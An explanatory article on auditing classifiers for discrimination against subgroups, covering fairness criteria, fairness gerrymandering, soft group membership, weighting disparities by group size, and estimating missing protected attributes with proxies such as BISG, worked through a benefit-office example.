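# Finding the people a classifier discriminates against: how auditors define, measure and search for affected subgroups

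## What an audit of a classifier compares, and why the harmed group may be unlisted

A classifier is a procedure, now usually a program trained on past cases, that sorts new cases into classes. Lenders use classifiers to predict which borrowers will repay, and benefit offices use them to flag claims that may be fraudulent. Fairness auditors check whether such a system treats some people worse than others. In one well-known audit, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. They compared its error rates across racial groups and found a disparity, as Zaccour, Binns and Rocher recount in *Access Denied* (2025).

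The reporters knew beforehand which groups to compare. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment, and anyone auditing a court's risk score would think of it. But a classifier can pass every such comparison and still perform badly for a narrower group that nobody listed, such as single parents under 30. Finding such a group is harder than checking a listed one, though both tasks use the same few comparisons.

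### Decisions, outcomes and error rates

The auditor wants to know the classifier's decision and the true outcome for each person. In a fraud check, the decision is positive if the system flags the claim, and the true outcome is positive if the claim was fraudulent. "Positive" only names the class the system looks for, so a positive decision can be good for the person, as when a loan is approved, or bad, as when a benefit claim is flagged. Counting the people with each combination of decision and true outcome gives a four-cell table called the confusion matrix.

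| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claim | true positive | false negative |
| Honest claim | false positive | true negative |

The false positive rate uses only the bottom row and is the number of honest people flagged divided by the number of all honest people. The false negative rate uses only the top row and is the number of fraudulent claims not flagged divided by the number of all fraudulent claims. An auditor computes one of these rates for a group, computes the same rate for the people the group is compared with (the comparison rate), and calls the difference a disparity.

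Which rate to compare is a choice, and the choices can disagree. The simplest criterion is statistical parity, also called demographic parity: the classifier must give positive decisions at the same rate in every group. With Ŷ for the decision and A for a protected attribute that takes two values, the condition is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Auditors can check statistical parity without knowing the true outcomes, which is a large practical advantage. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) repeat two objections to it that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised earlier. First, a lender could satisfy statistical parity by accepting qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the acceptance percentages matched. Second, if the two groups default at different rates, a classifier that predicted every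 default correctly would violate it.

Their own criterion, equalized odds, uses the true outcome Y. It requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. For yes/no decisions, this means every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A perfect classifier always passes. The drawback is that the auditor must know who was honest, and a benefit office tends to learn that only about the people it investigates.

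Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the favourable true outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses the same name for a different condition, equal false positive rates. Equal false positive rates are the relevant condition for a fraud check, because the false positives are honest people whom the system puts under suspicion.

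Calibration applies to systems that produce a score between 0 and 1 before anyone makes a decision from it. A score is calibrated if about 60% of the people who receive a 0.6 are truly positive, and likewise for every other value. An auditor can require this within each group. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) mentions a related but looser criterion for yes-or-no decisions, predictive value parity, which requires that decisions to flag someone be correct equally often in every group, and that decisions not to flag someone be as well.

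Calibration within groups does not generally bring equal error rates, as Hardt and colleagues note, citing a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. For example, an office might give everyone in two groups of 100 people a score of either 0.2 or 0.6, and flag everyone who scores 0.6. In the first group, 50 people score 0.6, of whom 20 are honest, and 50 score 0.2, of whom 40 are honest. The office therefore flags 20 of the 60 honest people, or 33%. In the second group, 20 people score 0.6, of whom 8 are honest, and 80 score 0.2, of whom 64 are honest. There the office flags 8 of the 72 honest people, or 11%. The score is calibrated in both groups, but honest members of the first are three times as likely to be flagged.

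All these criteria use only the joint statistics of decision (or score), outcome and group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" and prove that two situations can have identical statistics, and so pass or fail identically, even though they have different causes and people might judge only one of them fair. An auditor who finds a disparity therefore still has to explain what caused it, and whether it is discrimination in law is a separate question.

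### Checking one attribute at a time

Suppose an auditor has picked a criterion and checks the protected attributes one at a time, first sex and then race. Kearns and colleagues give an example in which this fails completely. A population divides evenly by sex and by race, and the two attributes are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population. A classifier labels black men and white women positive and everyone else negative.

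| Rate of positive decisions | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who reads only the table's margins finds that the classifier gives a positive result to 50% of each sex and each race, and reports perfect statistical parity. But the rate is 100% or 0% in every combination of race and sex, which is the largest violation possible. False positive rates follow the same pattern if the true outcome is a coin toss unrelated to race and sex.

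Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to fix a result, and stress that it can happen unintentionally. In their experiments, standard training methods on real data produced similar violations in subgroups. The rate for women is the average of the rates for black women and white women, weighted by their numbers, so a high rate in one subgroup can cancel a low rate in the other. If a subgroup is small, its rate also has little effect on the average.

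American courts faced this problem well before machine learning researchers did. In May 1976 a federal district court in Missouri decided *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a suit by five black women. According to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), General Motors had hired no black women before 1964. When it laid people off by seniority in a later recession, every black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority system perpetuated the earlier discrimination.

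The court considered sex and race separately. General Motors had employed women for years before 1964, all of them white, and the court concluded from this that there was no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race suit against the same employer, which they said would defeat the purpose of suing as black women. Crenshaw's later article, *Why intersectionality can't wait*, describes a workforce in which the jobs open to black people were men's jobs and the jobs open to women were for whites. In 1977 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the layoff claim on the different ground that federal law protected neutral seniority systems even where they prolonged the effects of earlier discrimination.

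Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, connect the case to classifiers with an imaginary company that hires only 50 black men and 50 white women. The example oversimplifies the case. General Motors also employed white men, and nothing in the case suggests that its hiring rates by race or by sex were equal. The judge considered it enough that the company had hired some women, which is a cruder check than comparing hiring rates.

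He refused to look at the combination because the statute, he wrote, did not aim to create new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", and allowing them would open "the hackneyed Pandora's box". He was right that the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes/no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete combinations. If a description may leave attributes out, as "black women" leaves out age and religion, the number of possible groups rises to 59,048.

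Kearns and colleagues distinguish between the number of records an auditor needs and the time the audit takes. With d yes/no attributes, the records needed to estimate all 2ᵈ averages to within an error ε grow only in proportion to d/ε², which is manageable, but the time needed to check the groups one by one grows exponentially. The figure for records also concerns averages over the whole population, so it helps little with a group of a dozen people. Crenshaw's account of another case, *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, illustrates the difficulty with small groups. The plaintiff had statistics showing a significant gap between men and women in supervisory jobs, but the court would not let a black woman represent all women, which left her with figures on black women alone. Promoting just two more black women would have brought their number up to the expected average, and the court found no sufficient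 case of disparate impact.

Auditors also can't solve this problem by protecting every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it misclassified if an auditor may define that group after seeing the errors. The auditor therefore has to fix the candidate groups, those the search may return, before the search begins. These groups must be varied enough to include combinations that nobody thought of, but restricted enough that a bad result for one of them is meaningful.

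### What the auditor gets to see

The most useful material for an audit is a set of individual records, called the audit sample, with one row per person listing features, the decision and, where possible, the true outcome. The sample need not contain everything the classifier used. Kearns and colleagues assume an auditor who sees the protected attributes, the decision and the true outcome, but may not know that the operator also bought other data, such as consumer data.

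Operators often remove or disguise parts of their records before sharing them, to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage, and found that these changes can strongly increase the error in estimated disparities. They tested only groups chosen in advance, which they regard as one of the simplest auditing tasks. The error is probably larger for an unlisted group. For example, some operators share synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to resemble the real ones. Zaccour and colleagues warn that generating them can remove statistical outliers, who are more likely to belong to minorities.

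Some auditors get no records but can submit cases to the system and see its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this "black-box" access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it yields evidence about the actual system and lets the auditor test cases that have not yet come up. For example, an auditor could submit the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's age. But the auditor cannot learn from these tests how many real claimants resemble the submitted ones, and an invented claimant has no true outcome to check the system's answer against.

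The form of the classifier's output also affects how many samples an audit needs. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor draws samples until there is enough evidence to reach a conclusion about statistical parity. For one model on the ACS dataset, that took 2,349 samples on average when the auditor saw only yes/no decisions, and 708 when the auditor saw logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes its probabilities. In an easier test with the same kind of model, the auditor needed 191 samples with decisions alone and 77 with logits. The number of samples saved depends on how far the true parity gap is from the regulator's limit.

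Published aggregates are the weakest of the three. An operator can release a confusion matrix for each sex and each ethnic group, and can add random noise to protect individuals without making the figures much less accurate. This may be all an auditor needs to check the listed groups, but it shows almost nothing about combinations of them. In the example of Kearns and colleagues, the published rates would be 50% for every race and sex, but the rate for black women could be anything from 0% to 100%.

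### Ten thousand honest claimants

An invented example lets us compare methods on the same numbers. A benefit office runs a classifier that flags claims as suspicious. The office has 10,000 honest claimants, and the classifier wrongly flags 1,000 of them. Claimants under 30 count as "young."

| Honest claimants | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young single parents | 600 | 180 | 30% |
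| Everyone else | 9,400 | 820 | 8.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The disparity is 20 percentage points when the group is compared with all honest claimants, and about 21 when it is compared with everyone else. At everyone else's rate, the classifier would have flagged about 52 of the 600, so roughly 128 more people are under suspicion than would be at that rate. Since everyone here is honest, these figures can test only one of the criteria, the false positive rate.

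The office now checks for sex discrimination. Suppose men and women each make up half of the young single parents and half of everyone else, and within each group both sexes are flagged at the same rate. Each sex then has 5,000 honest claimants, of whom the classifier flags 500 (90 young single parents and 410 others). Both rates are exactly 10%, so the office passes. In a somewhat more realistic case, all 600 honest young single parents are women, women are still half of the 10,000 honest claimants, and the other 4,400 women are flagged at the same rate as the men. The rate is then 11.3% for women and 8.7% for men. The auditor sees a small gap but attributes it to women in general, although 4,400 of the 5,000 women are at no disadvantage.

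To get from the 1,000 wrong flags to the 600 people, the auditor first has to define what counts as belonging to a group, including when the records don't show who is a single parent. The auditor then works out the group's size as a share of the population, searches the candidate groups for those with a high error rate, and tests whether a rate like 30% could have turned up by chance among so many candidates. Finally, someone has to judge whether the office had a good reason for treating these people differently.

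## Defining a group by each person's probability of belonging to it

An auditor can describe any group with a membership function w(x), the probability that a person with recorded features x belongs to the group. If the benefit office records both age and family status, w(x) is 1 for young single parents and 0 for everyone else. If it doesn't record who is a single parent, w(x) might be 0.9 for one claimant and 0.3 for another. Membership is hard when w(x) is always 0 or 1, and soft when it can take values in between.

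Two averages turn w into the figures an audit needs. Let X be the features of a person picked at random, E the average over all such people, and h(X) the classifier's decision, which is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Then

group share = E[w(X)]

group's rate = E[w(X)h(X)] / E[w(X)].

With hard membership, where w is either 0 or 1, the formulas reduce to ordinary counting. Of the 10,000 honest claimants, 600 have w = 1, so the group's share is 0.06. The product w(X)h(X) is 1 only for the 180 young single parents whom the classifier flags, so its average is 0.018. Dividing 0.018 by 0.06 gives 30%, the same as 180/600. With soft membership the formulas stay the same, but each person counts in proportion to w.

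Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, describe replacing hard groups with weights as tilting the population. The auditor imagines a population in which people with a high weight w are more common and people with a low w are rarer, and measures how the classifier performs on it.

### What a value between 0 and 1 can mean

The formulas work for any w, but the meaning of the result depends on where the values of w came from. In the simplest case, each person either has the attribute or doesn't, but the records omit it. If the attribute is being a single parent, w(x) = 0.9 means that 90% of claimants with record x are single parents, which a survey could check. Auditors who infer ethnicity from surnames and addresses use w in this sense.

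Membership in a statistical cluster is harder to check. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, treat the population as a mixture of overlapping clusters. If cluster g makes up a fraction π(g) of the population and produces features x with density f(x | g), a person with features x belongs to g with probability

π(g) f(x | g) / Σⱼ π(j) f(x | j).

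The sum runs over all the clusters, so a person's probability of belonging to any one of them depends on who else is in the population. The same claimant could belong mostly to one cluster in a city office and mostly to another in a rural office.

Sometimes w is a weight that an optimiser chooses to make the measured error high, rather than a probability. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) uses the internal representation of a neural network, in which similar inputs lie close together. The optimiser places a centre μ in that space and gives an example at x the weight max(1 − τ(x − μ)², 0), where τ controls how quickly the weight falls off. It then adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average error as high as possible, while keeping the total weight above a minimum, which was 2% of the dataset for image models and 5% for others. A weight of 0.8 means only that an example lies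 near the centre of a region with many errors. Someone still has to look at the examples to work out what they have in common.

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) fix only the group's minimum share, α, and the attributes that may define it. They then find the worst group by ranking people by the error expected for their attributes and taking the top fraction α. In the benefit office, with age and family status as the attributes and α = 6%, the worst group is the young single parents, whose rate is 30%. With α = 10%, the group needs another 400 people, and these figures don't distinguish among the other 9,400 claimants. The optimiser can give each of them a weight of 400/9,400, or about 0.04, and the group's rate drops to 21.5%. That weight only brings the group up to 10% of claimants and isn't anyone's probability of being a young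 single parent.

### Effective sample size and the cost of rounding

Suppose the office doesn't record single parenthood but can use its other data to identify 500 likely single parents, each with w = 0.9, and 500 less likely ones, each with w = 0.3. Everyone else has w = 0. The weights add up to 450 + 150 = 600, so the group share is still 6%.

How precise is a rate computed from these weights? Survey statisticians answer with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise average:

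effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

If each decision has variance σ², a plain average of n decisions has variance σ²/n, while the weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)². Setting these equal and solving for n gives the formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is 600²/(500 × 0.81 + 500 × 0.09) = 360,000/450 = 800.

A group of 600 can have an effective size of 800 because the weighted average uses the records of 1,000 people, 400 of whom aren't in the group. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the effective size unchanged, so 1,000 people with w = 0.6 have the same effective size as 1,000 people who are certain to belong. The effective size therefore measures the random error in the weighted average, not how well the weights pick out the group.

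The derivation also assumes that every decision has the same variance and that the weights are known beforehand, as *balance* (2023), a paper on survey-weighting software, explains. The first assumption is usually only roughly true. The second is false if an optimiser uses the errors to set the weights, and the effective size then overstates how much evidence there is.

Instead of weighting people by their probability of membership, many auditors count only those above 0.5 as members. Suppose the classifier flags 180 of the 500 people with a probability of 0.9 and 60 of the 500 with a probability of 0.3. The weighted rate is (0.9 × 180 + 0.3 × 60)/600 = 30%. Rounding keeps only the first 500, which gives a rate of 36% and a share of 5%. It leaves out the 150 expected members in the second 500, who are flagged less often, and includes an expected 50 nonmembers in the first.

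*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this distortion can get, using the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The advantaged group makes up 70 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30 of the 100 in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for that group and 30% for the other, a gap of 40 points. Rounding assigns everyone in a neighbourhood to its majority group and gives a gap of 100 points, while the weighted estimate gives the correct 40.

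Soft weights can be less accurate than rounding. Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is right in large samples if, among people with the same features, the decision doesn't depend on actual membership. A classifier that uses data the auditor can't see may violate this condition. Suppose it flags 30% of the actual single parents and 8.7% of everyone else, whatever their w. The weighted rate is then 24.7% and the rounded rate is 27.9%. Both are too low, but the rounded rate is closer to the true 30%.

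Rounding is riskiest for a group that is hard to recognise. If no claimant has a w above 0.4, rounding leaves the group with no members, however many people belong to it. Dai and colleagues find that dividing each person among clusters in proportion to probability gives better guarantees for small groups than assigning each person to the most likely cluster.

### Why the candidate groups must be restricted

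The formulas allow the trivial group mentioned earlier, the people the classifier got wrong. If w is 1 for the 1,000 wrongly flagged claimants and 0 for everyone else, the share is 10% and the false positive rate is 100%.

Making w a function of the features alone, so that two people with identical records always get the same value, solves the problem only when the records are coarse. If they contain only age band and family status, the auditor can't separate the 180 wrongly flagged young single parents from the 420 others, and the highest rate available is 30%. With enough detail, nearly every record is unique, and a function of the features can list the 1,000 people. If the auditor sees everything the classifier sees, w can also select everyone the classifier flags, since that is itself a function of the features, and this group's false positive rate is 100%.

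Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict groups in two ways. Membership may depend only on protected attributes, and the set of candidate groups must have limited complexity, measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of records from which the candidate groups can pick out every possible subset. For example, suppose the candidate groups are all age ranges. For two people of different ages, there are ranges that contain both, only the younger, only the older, and neither. But with three people, no range contains the youngest and the oldest without the one in the middle, so age ranges have VC dimension 2. If every possible set of people is a candidate group, the VC dimension is infinite, because the groups can pick out every subset of any number of records.

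Cherian and Candès note that most collections of groups that people can interpret have a finite VC dimension, including intervals, rectangles and half-spaces (everyone on one side of a straight cut through the data). With a finite dimension, a large enough sample gives reliable figures for all the groups at once. For a fixed classifier, m records and candidate groups of VC dimension d, the results of Kearns and colleagues bound the error in share times disparity, with probability 1 − δ, by something of the order of

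√((d log m + log(1/δ)) / m).

Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the VC dimension of a class doubles the number of records needed, and halving the error quadruples it. For soft groups, where w(x) can take any value between 0 and 1, Dai and colleagues use a version of the VC dimension called the pseudodimension. Each record is paired with a cutoff, and the pseudodimension is the VC dimension of the yes/no answers to whether w(x) exceeds that cutoff.

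There is also a moral case for the restriction. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduces multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within many subsets of the population at once. According to the paper, a predictor is arguably discriminatory if it treats part of a group like the rest when that part was identifiable in advance as different. Young single parents are identifiable in advance, whereas the 1,000 wrongly flagged claimants, as a set, are identifiable only once the errors are known.

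With this restriction, an audit can't return a group outside the candidates. If the office allows only one attribute at a time, young single parents will show up at most as a raised rate for young people and a raised rate for single parents.

### Weighing a disparity by the size of the group

Once the candidates are fixed, the auditor needs a way to rank them. Kearns and colleagues multiply the group share by the disparity. A classifier satisfies their version of statistical parity if, for every candidate group g,

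Pr(g) × |Pr(h = 1) − Pr(h = 1 | g)| ≤ γ,

where γ is the tolerance. For false positives, with y = 0 for an honest person, the condition is

Pr(g, y = 0) × |Pr(h = 1 | y = 0) − Pr(h = 1 | g, y = 0)| ≤ γ.

The share in the false positive version is the fraction of the whole population that is both in the group and honest. If the 10,000 honest claimants are the whole population, the score for young single parents is 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.012. Adding 2,500 fraudulent claimants would lower the share to 0.048 and the score to 0.0096, although nothing would change for the honest claimants. An audit with a tolerance of 0.01 would detect the disparity only in the first case.

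Suppose the classifier also flags all 100 honest claimants who care for a disabled relative. Their rate is 100%, compared with an average of 10%, but their score is only 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. They therefore pass at γ = 0.01, even though the young single parents fail. No group of 111 people or fewer could fail at that tolerance, because the gap can't exceed 90 points.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object to weighting unfairness by a group's size. In their example, a classifier gives positive decisions to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its unfairness score is 0.175 under the statistical parity definition. If it is 1% of the population, the score is 0.007, though its members are treated just as badly. Foulds and colleagues limit the ratio between any two groups' rates, which doesn't depend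 on size. They accept that reducing unfairness for many people at the expense of a few can be defended on utilitarian grounds, but they argue that a definition meant to protect minorities shouldn't give them less weight because they are small.

Kearns and colleagues reply that any workable definition has to tolerate some error in small groups, because nobody can estimate their rates reliably. A group of ten people with a true rate of 10% has about a 7% chance of an observed rate of 30% or more. An auditor who checked 1,000 such groups would expect about 70 of them to look at least as badly treated as the young single parents. *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (2023) calls this danger "fairness overfitting", and also records the complaint that the size term overlooks discrimination against small groups.

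But random error justifies a smaller discount than this one. It shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so a correction for noise should multiply the gap by the square root of the group's size, not by the size itself. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, do roughly this for calibration errors, dividing each group's error by the standard deviation expected from chance. Without this step, their metric became noisy. Applying the same idea to false positive rates reverses the order of the two groups:

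| Group | Members | Gap from average | Share × gap | Gap × √members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young single parents | 600 | 20 points | 0.012 | 4.9 |
| Carers | 100 | 90 points | 0.009 | 9.0 |
| One wrongly flagged person | 1 | 90 points | 0.00009 | 0.9 |

Both weightings put the single person last, as any sensible measure should, but they rank the carers differently. Share times gap is in effect a count of people. Multiplied by 10,000, it gives 120 extra wrong flags among young single parents and 90 among carers, compared with the average rate. Ranking groups by this count is a reasonable way to decide where to act first, but it is a judgement about whose harm matters most, which sampling error doesn't settle.

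Multiplying the gap by the group's full share also has a computational advantage. If θ is the comparison rate, the share times the signed gap equals E[w(X)(h(X) − θ)]. This is a simple sum over people, so an auditor can search for groups with ordinary learning algorithms. Cherian and Candès point out that rescaling for group size destroys this form, so the auditor has to check every group separately.

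An auditor can also report both the gap and the product. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives the worst calibration error with and without dividing by group size, and lets the user set a minimum size. For the benefit office, reporting both would at least make the carers visible in the results.

### Choosing the comparison rate

So far the comparison has been with everyone, including the group itself. Another option is to compare the group with everyone else. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do this when they define an underperforming slice, a subset of data on which a model does worse than on the data outside it. The two gaps have a simple relation:

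gap from everyone = (1 − group share) × gap from everyone else.

For young single parents, the gap from everyone is 0.94 × 21.3 = 20 points, so it hardly matters whether we compare them with everyone or with everyone else. For a group that makes up 90% of the population, the gap from everyone is only a tenth of the gap from everyone else. With soft membership, we calculate the figure for "everyone else" by weighting each person by 1 − w(x), where w(x) is their probability of belonging to the group.

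Neither comparison separates the effect of single parenthood from that of youth. In *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) instead compare part of a protected class with similar people outside the class, for example black women with women who aren't black. For each person outside the class, their method estimates the probability p that someone with the same other features would be in it. It weights outsiders by p/(1 − p), so that those who most resemble class members count most. It then uses the weighted outsiders to predict what decisions the members would have received if membership made no difference. When few outsiders resemble the members, a few large weights dominate the prediction and the effective sample size is small.

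Suppose, for this comparison only, that the classifier flags 25% of honest claimants under 30 who aren't single parents. Young single parents are then 20 points above the average but only 5 points above their matched group, so most of the gap is associated with being young. Matching can also reveal a disparity that a comparison with the average misses. If the classifier flagged 10% of young single parents and 2% of other young claimants, young single parents would be flagged at the average rate but 8 points more often than their matched group. An auditor who reports only the 5-point matched gap in the first example omits that the office wrongly flags 30% of young single parents.

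The auditor also has to decide whether the direction of a gap matters. Kearns and colleagues use absolute gaps, which treat an unusually low rate like an unusually high one. As a result, a group and its complement always get the same score. The 9,400 other claimants are about 1.28 points below the average, so their score is also 0.94 × 0.0128, or about 0.012. A search by absolute gap could therefore return "everyone except young single parents".

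A signed gap avoids this, provided the auditor knows which direction is harmful. High rates are harmful for fraud flags, and low rates for loan approvals. Boxer and colleagues have the auditor choose the direction before the search. In their audit of COMPAS, Cherian and Candès look only for groups whose false positive rate is more than 5 points above the average, so they ignore favourable and trivial gaps.

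## Estimating membership when the protected attribute is not recorded

To compare ethnic groups, an auditor needs to know at least roughly who belongs to each, but records often lack this information. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, point out that American lenders are not allowed to collect race from applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans, though they do for mortgages. Health insurers lack it for most of their members, partly because people fear discrimination if they reveal it. Auditors then estimate the missing attribute from a proxy, which is recorded information that predicts it. The usual proxies for ethnicity are name and address.

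### From a name and an address to a probability

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname with the racial make-up of a neighbourhood, both taken from the census. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of belonging to the group divided by the probability of not belonging:

odds given surname and place = odds given surname × odds given place / odds in the whole country.

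If 40% of people with a claimant's surname are black, the surname gives odds of 40/60, or 0.67, that the claimant is black. If half the people in the claimant's neighbourhood are black, the address gives odds of 1. Both figures reflect the black share of the national population, so multiplying them counts that share twice, and we correct for this by dividing by the national odds. If the national share is 12%, those odds are 12/88, or 0.136. The combined odds are 0.67 × 1 / 0.136 = 4.9, a probability of 83%. For someone with the same surname in a neighbourhood that is 5% black, the probability is 20%.

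As Chen and colleagues explain, the multiplication is valid only if surname and address are independent among people of the same race. For example, black people with this surname must be as likely as other black people to live in this neighbourhood. That is unlikely to be exactly true, so the probabilities are worth checking against people whose race is known.

Such checks give mixed results. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) used voter records from six southern states where voters report their race. Given one black voter and one other voter chosen at random, the method gives the black voter the higher probability of being black 85% to 90% of the time. But *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann) applied BISG to 100,000 voters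 in North Carolina and labelled people black if their probability exceeded 0.5. Half of those labelled black weren't (47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups). With a cutoff of 0.7, 38% were still white. If the probabilities had been accurate, at most 30% of the people above 0.7 would have been anything other than black, so BISG overstated the probabilities for these voters.

A first name may be enough to estimate sex, with w equal to the share of people with that name who are women. LinkedIn infers gender from first names and pronouns, and age from graduation dates.

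### Weighting and rounding in two districts

The auditor can use these probabilities as weights or round them to labels. Suppose the benefit office serves two districts, each with 500 honest claimants. In the first, each claimant has a probability of 0.8 of belonging to an ethnic minority, and the classifier flags 30% of claimants. In the second, the probability is 0.2 and the classifier flags 10%.

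Weighting gives the minority a rate of (400 × 30% + 100 × 10%)/500 = 26%, and everyone else a rate of (100 × 30% + 400 × 10%)/500 = 14%. Rounding counts everyone in the first district as minority and everyone in the second as non-minority, so the rates are 30% and 10%.

The weighted gap of 12 points is correct if the classifier treats minority claimants like their neighbours. But the classifier may also flag them more often within each district:

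| | Minority claimants | Flagged | Other claimants | Flagged | District rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First district | 400 | 33% | 100 | 18% | 30% |
| Second district | 100 | 22% | 400 | 7% | 10% |
| Both | 500 | 30.8% | 500 | 9.2% | 20% |

The district rates have not changed, so both estimates stay the same. The true gap is now 21.6 points, and the weighted estimate of 12 points misses almost half of it.

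Chen and colleagues derive the size of this error. Let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, Ŷ the decision, and Z the proxy, here the district. In large samples,

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(A, Ŷ | Z)] / Pr(A = 1).

The covariance measures how membership and decisions vary together among people with the same proxy value. For yes/no variables, it equals p(1 − p) times the gap within the district, where p is the probability of membership. In both districts, this is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.024. Dividing by the group's share, 0.5, gives 4.8 points, the amount by which the weighted 26% falls short of 30.8%. The estimate for the other claimants is too high by the same amount.

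Weighting and rounding can also overestimate the gap in approval rates. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a lender favours disadvantaged applicants over others in the same neighbourhood but still approves more people in the rich neighbourhood, where few disadvantaged applicants live. The true gap is 10 points, but weighting gives about 18 and rounding gives 46.

An auditor who has all the classifier's inputs can avoid the error by using them all as the proxy. People with identical inputs get identical decisions, so the covariance is zero. But the auditor then has to estimate the probability of membership given all those inputs, and the census gives that probability only for names and places.

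The error from rounding has no such simple formula, because it combines differences between districts with differences within them. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications that recorded race, using only the applicant's census tract as the proxy. Rounding exaggerated the gap in approvals between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated it. Raising the probability required for a label from 0.5 to 0.9 made the exaggeration worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. Chen and colleagues still don't recommend the lower cutoff, because its smaller error came from two larger errors that happened to offset each other.

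The American consumer finance regulator used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally. The case was controversial partly because other studies had found that BISG overstated disparities.

### Bounding the disparity

The covariance is usually unknown. The office's records link decisions to addresses and the census links race to addresses, but neither links race to decisions. Kallus and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of these two kinds can't determine the disparity unless the proxy fully predicts race or the decision, or the auditor adds an assumption. They instead calculate every value of the disparity that is consistent with the data.

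The first district has 400 minority claimants and 150 flags. Minority claimants must have received at least 50 of those flags, because there are only 100 other people, and they could have received all 150. In the second district, minority claimants could have received anywhere from 0 to all 50 of the flags. In general, if the probability of membership is p and the flag rate is r, the fraction of a district that is both in the group and flagged lies between max(0, p + r − 1) and min(p, r).

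Across both districts, then, the classifier flagged between 50 and 200 of the 500 minority claimants, or 10% to 40%. As that rate rises, the rate for everyone else falls from 30% to 0%. The minority rate could therefore be anywhere from 20 points lower to 40 points higher than the rate for everyone else, so we can't tell from the data which group fares worse.

Kallus and colleagues found similarly wide ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications when they used county and income as proxies, and every range included zero. They got a clearer result with a stronger proxy in their study of a rule for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Using genetic variants that correlate with both race and dose, they showed that among patients who needed a high dose, the rule recommended one less often to Asian patients than to others.

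A small sample with known race can narrow the range considerably. Elzayn and colleagues add a second estimate, the slope from regressing the decision on the probability of membership. In the two districts, the slope is (30 − 10)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 33.3 points. The regression in effect extrapolates from districts that are 20% and 80% minority to ones that are 0% and 100% minority. The estimate is wrong if, among people of the same race, the flag rate varies with the probability of membership. Here the classifier flags 33% of minority claimants in the first district but only 22% in the second, so the slope is too steep.

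Writing b for the probability of membership, they show that in large samples

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Ŷ, A | b)] / Var(A)

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(Ŷ, b | A)] / Var(b).

If both covariances are positive, the true disparity lies between the two estimates, and the weighted estimate is the lower one. If both are negative, the true disparity is still between them, but the weighted estimate is the higher one. In our example both covariances are positive, and the true disparity of 21.6 lies between the estimates of 12 and 33.3. If the signs differ, both estimates err in the same direction, so the true disparity does not lie between them. The auditor therefore uses the labelled sample to check the signs, because this takes far fewer people than measuring the disparity directly.

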